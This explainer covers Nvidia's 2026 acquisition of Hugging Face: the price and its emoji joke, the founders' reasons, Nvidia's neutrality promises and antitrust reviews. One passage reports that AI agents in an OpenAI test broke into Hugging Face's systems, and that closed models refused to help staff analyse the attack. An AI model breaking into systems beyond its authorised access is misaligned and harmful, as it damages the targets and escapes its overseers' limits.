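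Delangue described a different aim in a July 2026 podcast, saying the company wanted to capture a small percentage of the value people create on the platform, according to Recall's *Hugging Face's CEO on why companies are done renting their AI* (2026), an automatic summary of the interview. That leaves most of the value to others, but much of it goes to businesses that use the models rather than to people like Hartford who make them.

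## Why did the founders agree to sell to Nvidia in 2026?

In a joint television interview with Huang on the morning of the announcement, Delangue said that open-source AI needed more money and attention than Hugging Face could give it, and that Nvidia wanted the same thing he did. Huang said that other companies were bidding and that $12.9 billion was "what it took to close the deal" (CNBC, *Nvidia Founder & CEO Jensen Huang and Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue*, 2026). Delangue's reasons explain fairly well why he preferred Nvidia to other buyers, but less well why he sold at all, especially as he had reportedly turned Nvidia down a year earlier.

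### Nvidia's earlier dealings with the company

In 2018 Hugging Face was a minor user of Nvidia's products, renting V100 chips through Google. Nvidia's short post about the chatbot that year was partly an advertisement for the chips.

Nvidia later became a Hugging Face customer in turn. In an undated post on the Hub, Delangue welcomed it to the paid plan for large organisations and said that almost 2,000 of its staff were using the site. At the 2026 list price of $50 a person per month, that would come to about $1.2 million a year, though Nvidia may well have negotiated a discount. According to PYMNTS, the two companies also let developers use Nvidia's computing power through Hugging Face. Nvidia bought a small stake in Hugging Face's 2023 funding round.

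According to Outlook Business, the Financial Times reported in January 2026 that Nvidia had tried to buy a bigger stake in Hugging Face the year before. Nvidia offered $500 million at a valuation of $7 billion, or about 7% of the company, and Hugging Face refused. Though far too small to give Nvidia control, the stake would have made it the largest minority shareholder, according to Forlini, and the founders wanted to keep the site independent.

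Delangue didn't confirm the offer when reporters asked him about it in September. He said reports about the company's fundraising could be "quite far from reality" because Hugging Face never comments on it publicly. But he had discussed the 2023 round with Bloomberg. He didn't say what the Financial Times had got wrong, so Nvidia probably did make an offer of some kind. He did confirm that Hugging Face had received "quite a lot of offers" to buy the whole company over the years and had turned them all down.

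### The July breach

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents from one of its tests had broken into Hugging Face's systems. CNBC's Becky Quick asked Delangue whether this had made him think he needed more money. He answered with a lesson about open models, saying that closed models had refused to help his staff analyse the attack but an open-weight model had helped.

Companies that sell access to closed models often block requests that look like hacking, which can include requests from people investigating an attack. If investigators run an open-weight model on their own computers, no outside company can cut them off.

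This is a good reason to want open-weight models, but it isn't much of a reason to sell to Nvidia, since Hugging Face was still independent when it used one to defend itself. Delangue and Huang also argued more broadly on CNBC that spreading the technology widely helps defenders, because they can match attackers' tools and greatly outnumber them. That depends on most defenders using those tools well. An attacker needs only one way in, and a small business such as the bakery may not have anyone looking for it.

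The breach may have mattered for the simpler reason Quick suggested. Hugging Face had about 250 employees in 2025 and was storing files for millions of people. In his announcement, Huang lists safety and reliability among the things Nvidia's engineers could improve.

### The open letter

Around 20 July, reports came out that the Trump administration was again considering a ban on Chinese AI models. Nolan (2026) explains in *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, reports* that some of these models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, rivalled the leading American ones at a much lower cost.

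Twenty-five companies published a letter called *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face signed it, and Huang shared it in his first post on X, Fortune (2026) reported that day. The letter begins with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose approach produced software that now supports most of the internet. The companies ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models".

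The letter doesn't mention China directly, and none of the 25 companies that first signed it sold access to a closed frontier model (one of the most capable of the day), according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. That had changed by 2 August, when 235 companies had signed, including Amazon and OpenAI (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

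Hugging Face had a lot to lose from a ban on Chinese models, which made up a large share of its recent downloads. Nvidia evidently took the danger seriously too, since it warned investors when it announced the purchase that government restrictions on open models could hurt the site.

Delangue told CNBC that the letter showed the "mission alignment" between him and Huang. By August, though, he was just as aligned with OpenAI, whose agents had recently been in Hugging Face's servers. The letter may have impressed him more because it showed that Huang would argue for open models in Washington, where Huang has far more influence than the head of a 250-person startup, but neither man gave this as a reason.

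### From first talks to announcement

Delangue said he went to see Huang during the summer and told him, "we want to make open source AI big", and that Huang replied, "let's do it". Delangue confirmed that their discussions began only after the letter came out on 24 July.

News of a sale leaked about a month later, when Business Insider reported that several companies were interested in buying Hugging Face but that the talks had not yet produced a signed agreement. Nolan says the story appeared on the weekend of 22 and 23 August, while SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia reportedly acquires AI project hosting platform Hugging Face for $12.9B* (2026) dates it to Monday 24 August. On the evening of Wednesday 26 August, The Information reported that Nvidia had agreed to pay $12.9 billion.

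If Delangue's memory and The Information's report are both right, the companies reached a price within 33 days of their first conversation. Delangue said the talks went quickly because the fit was so obvious. Competition from other bidders would also have given Nvidia a reason to hurry.

Nvidia announced the purchase on 3 September and notified the US securities regulator the same morning. The filing's name includes the date 2 September, so the companies may have signed the final contract only the day before the announcement.

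### What Nvidia agreed to pay

Nvidia would pay about $11.9 billion in cash to Hugging Face's shareholders and up to $1 billion in equity to its employees, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the filing, *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026). A language model wrote that summary, but PYMNTS reports the same figures, citing Reuters. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve it.

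Gould, King and Metz report in *Nvidia buys AI platform Hugging Face for $US13 billion* that the $12.93 billion headline price includes the employees' equity. Shareholders would therefore receive slightly less than that price suggests. The 2023 investors' $235 million would become about $620 million, not the $675 million the full price implies.

Only employees who join Nvidia can get the equity. Companies usually hand over such shares gradually, so that anyone who leaves early loses the rest. An equal split of $1 billion among 250 people would give each of them $4 million, although Nvidia is unlikely to split it equally. When Quick asked about the plan, Huang confirmed it before Delangue said he wasn't commenting. "The talent is everything," Huang said. The sale doesn't include the models on the Hub, and anyone can already copy the code of the Transformers library. The people who maintain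 the library and know the researchers who use it would be much harder to replace.

### The joke in the price

Huang's announcement gives the price to the last dollar: $12,930,300,000. Every character on a computer has a code number, and the code for the hugging face emoji is U+1F917. The part after the plus sign is a hexadecimal number, which means that it counts in sixteens instead of tens. Hexadecimal needs sixteen digits, so it uses 0 to 9 and then the letters A to F for 10 to 15. F is therefore 15, and each place is worth sixteen times as much as the place to its right:

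1F917 = (1 × 65,536) + (15 × 4,096) + (9 × 256) + (1 × 16) + 7

= 65,536 + 61,440 + 2,304 + 16 + 7

= 129,303

Multiplying 129,303 by $100,000 gives the price exactly.

If the two sides had first settled on $12.9 billion, the joke added $30.3 million, or about 0.2%, to the price. Because the exact figure was chosen as a joke, it is weak evidence of how Nvidia valued the company.

### Why Nvidia wanted to buy it

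Nvidia's biggest customers are trying to depend on it less. Nolan lists OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic among the companies developing their own chips. Designing a chip is very expensive, but it can pay off for a company that runs the same few models for millions of people.

The company that runs a closed model decides which chips process the bakery's emails. If the bakery downloads a large open-weight model instead, it has to buy or rent the chips itself, and they will usually be Nvidia's. Nvidia would be safer with a hundred thousand customers like the bakery, which will never design its own chips, than with a handful of giants that are all working on replacements for Nvidia's. Huang told CNBC that cloud companies make up half of Nvidia's business and that open models largely drive the other half. He didn't give figures for open models alone.

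Nvidia has a good reason to want open-weight models to do well, but that doesn't explain why it needs to own the site where people download them. The Hub was growing without Nvidia owning it, and its users were already running models on Nvidia's chips. Many downloads also never lead to a chip sale, since the median model downloaded in 2025 was small enough to run on a laptop.

The purchase makes more sense if Hugging Face was likely to be sold anyway. Huang said that his first thought when Delangue came to him was "oh, no", because he wanted the company to stay independent, but added that "there are other bidders". When Quick asked whether he had paid $12.9 billion to keep Hugging Face out of their hands, Huang said no, he had paid what it was worth, and then said that if the company was looking for a home, "Nvidia should be it". His answer suggests that keeping it from other bidders was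 at least part of the reason. A rival chipmaker that bought the Hub could have encouraged 18 million users to try its chips. The research firm Morningstar calls the purchase both offensive and defensive, and considers it too small to affect Nvidia's financial results.

Other people have suggested further benefits for Nvidia:

- **Influence over software.** Nvidia wants a tighter grip on the tools that people use to build AI, according to Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026). The Transformers library would help, because so many people use it to try out new models.
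- **Early information.** The analyst Naveen Chhabra told SiliconANGLE that Nvidia would see which models and datasets were becoming popular weeks before the technology press did, and could design its chips accordingly. But the Hub already publishes download counts, and a chip takes years to develop, so a few weeks' notice is worth less than it sounds.
- **Spare computers.** Nvidia has guaranteed some of its customers' computing deals, and Nolan suggests that it could use Hugging Face to rent out capacity that nobody else wants. For now, Hugging Face is too small to use up much of it.

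Nvidia could easily afford to buy Hugging Face for a mixture of these reasons. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said on 26 August that it had invested nearly $50 billion in AI laboratories, which she called "a small fraction" of the spare cash it expects to generate. Hugging Face would cost about a quarter as much as those investments. Fortune reports that it would be Nvidia's second-largest deal, after the roughly $20 billion it agreed to pay in December 2025 for the technology and staff of the chip startup Groq.

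The Wall Street Journal's profile of the founders presents the purchase as part of Nvidia's effort to challenge the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic. Huang did not go that far. He told CNBC that he recommends people use closed models "as much as they can" if the models suit them, and that Nvidia's own staff use them. OpenAI and Anthropic are among Nvidia's biggest customers, and he would like to sell chips for both open and closed models.

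### What Hugging Face wanted

Delangue told CNBC that open-source AI "needed more resources, more scale, more visibility". His goal is to have 100 million people building AI on the site within a few years, up from 18 million. (The unofficial transcript once has him saying 200 million, probably because somebody misheard "to 100 million".)

Serving that many users would be expensive. If storage grew in proportion to users, the Hub would need more than five times as much. The company would also need many more chips if the new users wanted to run models on the site, and Nvidia can supply those more easily than anyone.

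Delangue also worried about being left behind. He described two possible futures, one in which a few companies rent closed models to everyone else and one in which people can own and adapt their models. He mentioned that Anthropic was about to go public, which would give closed-model companies even more money. Larger companies were also buying other businesses that help customers use a range of models. The payments company Stripe had recently bought OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many models, for more than $7 billion.

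However, the $11.9 billion goes to Hugging Face's shareholders, whereas a funding round would have put money into the company itself. Hugging Face will get whatever Nvidia later decides to spend on it, and Huang has promised infrastructure and engineering help without naming a sum. If Delangue mainly wanted resources, the $500 million he reportedly refused in 2025 would have been a more direct way to get them.

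Hugging Face wasn't short of money, and it could probably have raised another funding round by again selling small stakes to several competing companies. Delangue didn't say on CNBC why he had ruled this out.

Nvidia was a natural partner because it has put more than 500 models and 250 datasets on the Hub. Huang calls it the largest contributor of open models in the world "by far", while Delangue more cautiously called it the largest American contributor. Neither claim is true if you only count uploads, since the account mradermacher has far more repositories, but Nvidia has released far more original work than most companies its size.

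### What the founders' account leaves out

Delangue did not mention the price, $11.9 billion in cash, on CNBC. He also didn't say how much of the company he, Chaumond and Wolf own, but every 1% would bring its owner about $119 million. The early investors had reasons to want a sale too. Some had been waiting for a return since 2017, and venture capital funds usually have to return money to their own backers after about ten years. These investors would have expected a strong justification if Delangue had turned down the offer.

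He said even less about the other bidders. When Quick asked who they were and whether they included any of his existing investors, he replied that it didn't matter much. Huang added, "It only matters who wins." Salesforce was reportedly one of the bidders, and its investment arm had led the 2023 funding round, so at least one existing investor was probably involved.

Delangue said that he went to Huang first, whereas SiliconANGLE reported that Nvidia was thought to have joined in after Salesforce showed interest. Both could be true if Salesforce approached Hugging Face and Delangue then took the news to the buyer he preferred. Huang's recollection that other companies were already interested when Delangue came to see him supports this. In that case, the sale may have begun with an offer from Salesforce, and the shared mission Delangue spoke of explains only why he then went to Nvidia.

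It is still odd that the founders reportedly refused to sell Nvidia 7% of the company because they valued their independence, then agreed a year later to sell it the whole company. The higher price must have helped, since shareholders will get 70% more than the company's valuation in the refused offer. Delangue says that "the planets aligned" in the summer and that his confidence in Nvidia had grown.

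Another, more practical argument for a full sale, which Delangue didn't make, is that a 7% stake would have made Hugging Face look less neutral to Nvidia's competitors. Nvidia would also have had little reason to keep funding the site's growth after investing the $500 million. As the owner, it would have $12.93 billion at stake in keeping the site's users happy.

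## Would Hugging Face stay neutral under Nvidia, and will the deal go through?

Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will work with any chip, cloud or model. If it keeps its word, it can't shut out competitors, but it could still make its own chips the easiest to use. The US Justice Department is examining whether the purchase would harm competition. The sale still needed clearance as of 4 December 2026, but the department will probably allow it, perhaps with conditions.

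### What Nvidia promised

In his announcement, Huang wrote that Hugging Face would "remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem" and keep supporting open models "from every model builder". He said developers would choose their own models, frameworks, clouds and chips, and nobody would need Nvidia's chips to build on the site or deploy through it.

Nvidia would be paying partly for this neutrality. The site works with chips that compete with Nvidia's. This is a big reason so many developers and companies use it, according to *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026).

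Three of the promises also appear in Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator, according to Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks whether the company keeps them. Nvidia said there that the platform will stay open, that people can upload and download what they choose, and that other chipmakers' products will stay supported. The fourth promise, that Nvidia's chips won't be required, appeared on Huang's X account and Nvidia's blog. A company that misleads investors in a filing can face penalties and shareholder lawsuits, but that wouldn't help developers if Nvidia meant the promises when it made them and later changed its mind. Huang gave no end date for the promises and named nobody outside Nvidia to check on them.

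Nvidia's board accepted Huang's resignation on 11 November after reports about his personal conduct, according to NPR, and Kress became interim chief executive. Delangue wrote on X that it was a very sad day, and that Hugging Face would fight harder than ever for open-source AI. Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l'IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026) questioned whether Nvidia's support for open models would outlast him. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November, and he was back at work on 1 December. Delangue said the changes had not derailed the purchase, EconoTimes reported. If the board had picked a successor less interested in open models, Hugging Face's users would have had little power to hold Nvidia to what Huang had said.

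Nvidia's promise to support every model builder also depends on governments. Its filing covers the risk that the US government bans Chinese models, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* (2026). Such a ban would force Nvidia to remove some of the site's most popular models.

Huang's announcement leaves several things out:

- He doesn't mention how the site will rank models in its search results and lists of popular models. Nvidia has more than 500 models of its own there.
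- Users can choose which company runs a model for them, but he doesn't say which one the site will pick for people who don't choose. Nvidia would have a reason to pick itself, since it has committed to pay for computing power that Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Nears $12.9B Deal for Hugging Face, Escalating AI Ecosystem Strategy* expects it to sell more easily through Hugging Face.
- He promises support for other companies' chips, but not that it will arrive as quickly or work as well as support for Nvidia's.
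- He doesn't say whether Nvidia's staff could see what its competitors store in private repositories, or which unreleased models they are testing.

### How could the site favour Nvidia without excluding anyone?

Suppose the bakery's programmer wants to run a larger complaint sorter on a rented chip. Hugging Face offers an Nvidia chip for $1 an hour and an AMD chip for 80 cents (both prices are invented), and either can run the model. Hugging Face has already selected the Nvidia chip and its engineers have tested the settings, so it works after one click. They haven't yet tested the AMD chip. The programmer would need an afternoon to make it work, which would cost the bakery $200 in wages.

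If the chip ran all day, AMD's would save the bakery

$0.20 × 24 × 30 = $144 a month

and the afternoon would pay for itself in about six weeks. But the bakery gets only two hundred emails a day, so it might rent the chip for an hour each night. Then it would save $6 a month, and the afternoon would take nearly three years to pay off. The programmer would sensibly stick with Nvidia.

AMD couldn't easily win the bakery back by cutting its price. Even if the chip were free, the bakery would save only $30 a month and need almost seven months to recover the $200. Nvidia would still have kept all its promises, since AMD's chip is listed on the page and anyone can choose it.

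This kind of favouritism is hard to object to because the one-click option is also useful to the bakery. TechRepublic's *Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face Bet* likewise says large companies would find it simpler to use tools, chips and clouds that work closely together, but harder to change suppliers later. A regulator could hardly forbid Hugging Face from making Nvidia's chips work well. It could ask Hugging Face to put the same effort into AMD's chips, but effort is hard to measure.

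Hugging Face already runs its paid hosting on Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2026). Favouring Nvidia after the sale would therefore prove little about the sale's effect unless the preference had grown. To detect a change, observers could start recording now how many days after release each new model takes to run properly on each company's chips.

### The critics and the replies

Hartford, the developer who called the Transformers library a gatekeeper, accepts that Hugging Face has so far had an innocent reason to favour Nvidia, because most of its users have Nvidia chips. He told Forlini that the purchase would give it a bad one. He thought "the dynamics of ownership" would be enough, without a conspiracy. If ten engineers have time to support one new chip this month, and their employer makes one of the candidates, they could favour it without being ordered to.

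Hartford is making a prediction and has no example of Hugging Face mistreating AMD, but Nvidia has a strong motive for it to do so. The analyst Naveen Chhabra told SiliconANGLE that Nvidia was securing the software layer because "hardware-only companies get commoditized over time", meaning customers start treating their chips as interchangeable and buy the cheapest. A perfectly neutral Hugging Face would speed that up. If every model ran equally well on every chip after one click, the bakery would choose AMD and save its 20 cents.

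Other analysts worry about the deal's effect on hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These companies design their own chips and want developers to use them. Kelly (2026) writes in *Nvidia's Hugging Face acquisition could pose a big threat to hyperscalers* that the purchase could help Nvidia "shape where AI workloads are built and deployed".

AMD has a lot at stake. Its *AAI 2026* (2026), an announcement of new chips and software, names Hugging Face beside PyTorch and vLLM as one of the leading open-source frameworks. If Hugging Face neglected AMD's chips, AMD's engineers could write the missing code themselves, because the Transformers library is open source, but Hugging Face's staff would still decide whether to accept it into the official version. AMD and Google appear to have said little in public about the purchase. Both own shares in Hugging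 Face, so they also stand to make money from it.

Huang has answered the critics with the list of promises. Delangue says Hugging Face will stay independent and won't put Nvidia's hardware ahead of other companies' chips. This goes further than Huang's announcement because it rules out favouritism as well as exclusion. But after the acquisition Delangue would work for Nvidia, which could overrule him.

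There is also a commercial reason to believe them. Michael Monaghan, a partner at the investment firm Founder ETFs, told Axios that keeping the site open to all chips "preserves its neutrality and retains the developers". If the developers left, Nvidia would lose much of what it is paying for.

This argument is convincing for changes developers would notice. If Hugging Face banned models made for AMD's chips, developers would complain immediately. But they might never notice if the Nvidia option were always selected by default, or if bugs affecting AMD chips took three weeks longer to fix. Nvidia could gain a good deal from such small advantages without losing many users.

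Leaving is also easier for one company than for everyone at once. The noze article *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face* points out that the address of Hugging Face's site is written into its software, which downloads models from there by default. A programmer can change the address with one setting, and many people in China, where the site is blocked, already use copies hosted elsewhere. But a developer who moves a model to a rival site loses Hugging Face's audience, which stays because the other models are there.

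### What happened to GitHub

When Microsoft agreed to buy GitHub for $7.5 billion in June 2018, many programmers feared that Microsoft would favour its own products, and some moved their code to a rival, GitLab. AiSeek's *DOJ probes Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition* (2026), an automated news summary, calls the GitHub purchase the closest comparison, though not an equivalent one. Microsoft made promises very similar to Nvidia's.

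| What Microsoft and GitHub said in 2018 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Developers could send their code to "any operating system, any cloud and any device" | They still can, including to Amazon's and Google's clouds |
| GitHub would operate independently | It had its own chief executive until 2025, when Microsoft moved it into its CoreAI division |
| GitHub would keep developing Atom, its text editor for programmers, alongside Microsoft's competing editor | GitHub shut Atom down in December 2022 |

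GitHub has done well by most measures since Microsoft bought it. It had 28 million developers at the time of the sale and more than 180 million by late 2025. It also made private repositories free. Some of this would have happened anyway, since GitHub was already growing fast and GitLab already offered free private repositories.

GitHub gradually lost much of its independence. Its chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, announced in August 2025 that he was leaving, and Microsoft didn't replace him. GitHub's remaining leaders began reporting to CoreAI, the division that builds Microsoft's AI tools. That October, GitHub told its staff to prioritize moving its systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, over most new features. Developers could still use other clouds, so Microsoft kept its main promise to them.

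The biggest dispute was about something Microsoft's 2018 promises hadn't covered, because nobody had thought to ask. In 2021 GitHub introduced Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code and was trained on public code, much of it on GitHub. Some programmers sued, arguing that it reproduced their work without following their licences, and a judge later dismissed most of their claims. Similarly, the disagreement over Hugging Face in 2033 may be about a use of the site that neither Huang nor his critics have thought of.

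The comparison with Microsoft's purchase of GitHub is too favorable to Nvidia. Microsoft was behind Amazon in cloud computing in 2018, whereas Nvidia is far ahead of everyone in AI chips. When the European Commission approved the GitHub purchase, it reasoned that Microsoft lacked the market power to close GitHub to competing services, and that developers could switch if it tried. A regulator would have more trouble concluding that Nvidia lacks such power.

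The other problem is that ordinary code usually runs about as well on Amazon's computers as on Microsoft's, so GitHub had few chances to make it run better on one than the other. But AI models need careful adjustment for each type of chip. Hugging Face's engineers do some of that work, and they can do it sooner for one company's chips than for another's.

### What the Justice Department is asking

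Reuters reported on 28 October 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the department was asking how the purchase would affect competition. According to Stan, officials want to know whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether it could use Hugging Face to hurt its rivals. CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry, but not these questions.

The questions also cover Hugging Face's own competitors, Nvidia's investments and sales practices, and whether Nvidia has pressured customers, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* notes that the deal could also affect companies that rent out chips or run models for customers, since Hugging Face also sells computing infrastructure.

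The department's investigation of Nvidia began under President Biden and has continued under President Trump. Investigators have looked at two software companies that Nvidia bought, Run:ai and SchedMD. Run:ai's software divides a company's AI chips among its projects. SchedMD develops Slurm, a free program that schedules jobs on many of the world's supercomputers. When Nvidia bought SchedMD in December 2025, it promised to keep Slurm open source and neutral between chipmakers. Officials could compare Slurm's support for AMD's chips before and after that purchase, though a year is a short time to judge by.

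Stan reports that the department was also looking into whether Nvidia had avoided a merger review by licensing Groq's technology and hiring its top executives instead of buying the company. Nvidia is buying all of Hugging Face, so this deal has to go through a merger review.

Nvidia is in talks to buy or invest more in Reflection AI, which makes open models. If Nvidia owned more of the companies whose models compete on Hugging Face, it would have more reason to adjust the site's rankings.

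### How a US merger review works

Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify both the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, and one of the two agencies reviews the deal. The companies usually have to wait 30 days before completing it. During this time, officials can interview customers and competitors, and if they see no problem, they let the period run out. Companies sometimes withdraw their notification and refile it, which gives officials another 30 days.

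If the officials are still worried, they send a second request, which demands a huge amount of material, often including millions of emails and internal documents. Here, they might want to see whether anyone at Nvidia had written about using Hugging Face against AMD. The companies generally can't complete the deal until 30 days after both have supplied what the officials asked for, and supplying it can take months.

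To block a merger, the department has to persuade a judge that the deal may substantially reduce competition. It can also settle, for example by allowing the purchase if Nvidia accepts legally binding conditions.

AiSeek reports that the department asked Nvidia for information, which could mean a second request or less formal questions during the first 30 days. Nvidia signed the contract on 2 September and hopes to complete the deal by the end of June 2027, ten months later. A simple review would easily fit in that time, but a full investigation after a second request often takes about a year.

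### Will the department try to stop it?

Nvidia attempted a similar acquisition in 2020, when it agreed to buy Arm, whose chip designs are in nearly every smartphone, for $40 billion. Huang promised to keep licensing the designs to everyone, including Nvidia's competitors. The Federal Trade Commission didn't consider that enough and sued to block the deal in December 2021. Nvidia abandoned it two months later.

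The case against the Arm purchase was stronger. A phone-chip company that lost access to Arm's designs would have had to redesign its products and rewrite a lot of software, whereas a developer who lost access to Hugging Face could get most popular models elsewhere. Arm's customers, including Qualcomm, also objected loudly.

American courts have been sceptical of similar cases since then. In 2023 a judge refused to stop Microsoft from buying the games company Activision, partly because Microsoft had signed ten-year contracts, including one with Nvidia, to keep Activision's games available on competing services. Nvidia could now offer AMD and Google a similar contract guaranteeing that new models will run on their chips as soon as they run on Nvidia's. A contract would protect them much better than a blog post, because they could sue if Nvidia broke it.

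The department's public comment also gives Nvidia some reason for optimism. The department declined to discuss the inquiry but said it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI. It doesn't sound eager to block the country's leading AI chipmaker, although the officials conducting the inquiry may disagree with whoever wrote the statement.

### Regulators outside the United States

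Hugging Face is probably too small for an automatic review by the European Commission, which requires at least two of the companies involved to have €100 million or more in annual sales within the EU. Its worldwide annual revenue was an estimated $81 million at the end of 2025. But an EU country can refer a smaller deal to the Commission if its national law gives it the power to do so. Italy did this when Nvidia bought Run:ai, and the Commission approved that purchase without conditions in December 2024. France has a separate antitrust investigation into Nvidia.

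Britain can review a purchase even when the company being bought has small sales there. Since 2025 its rules have made this easier when the buyer already has a large share of a British market, as Nvidia does in AI chips.

China may be the least predictable. It approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020, on conditions that included Nvidia continuing to supply Chinese customers. In September 2025 its regulator said a preliminary investigation had found that Nvidia had broken Chinese antitrust law over that deal. China can also review mergers that fall below its usual sales thresholds. It blocks Hugging Face at home, but Chinese companies depend on the site to reach developers abroad.
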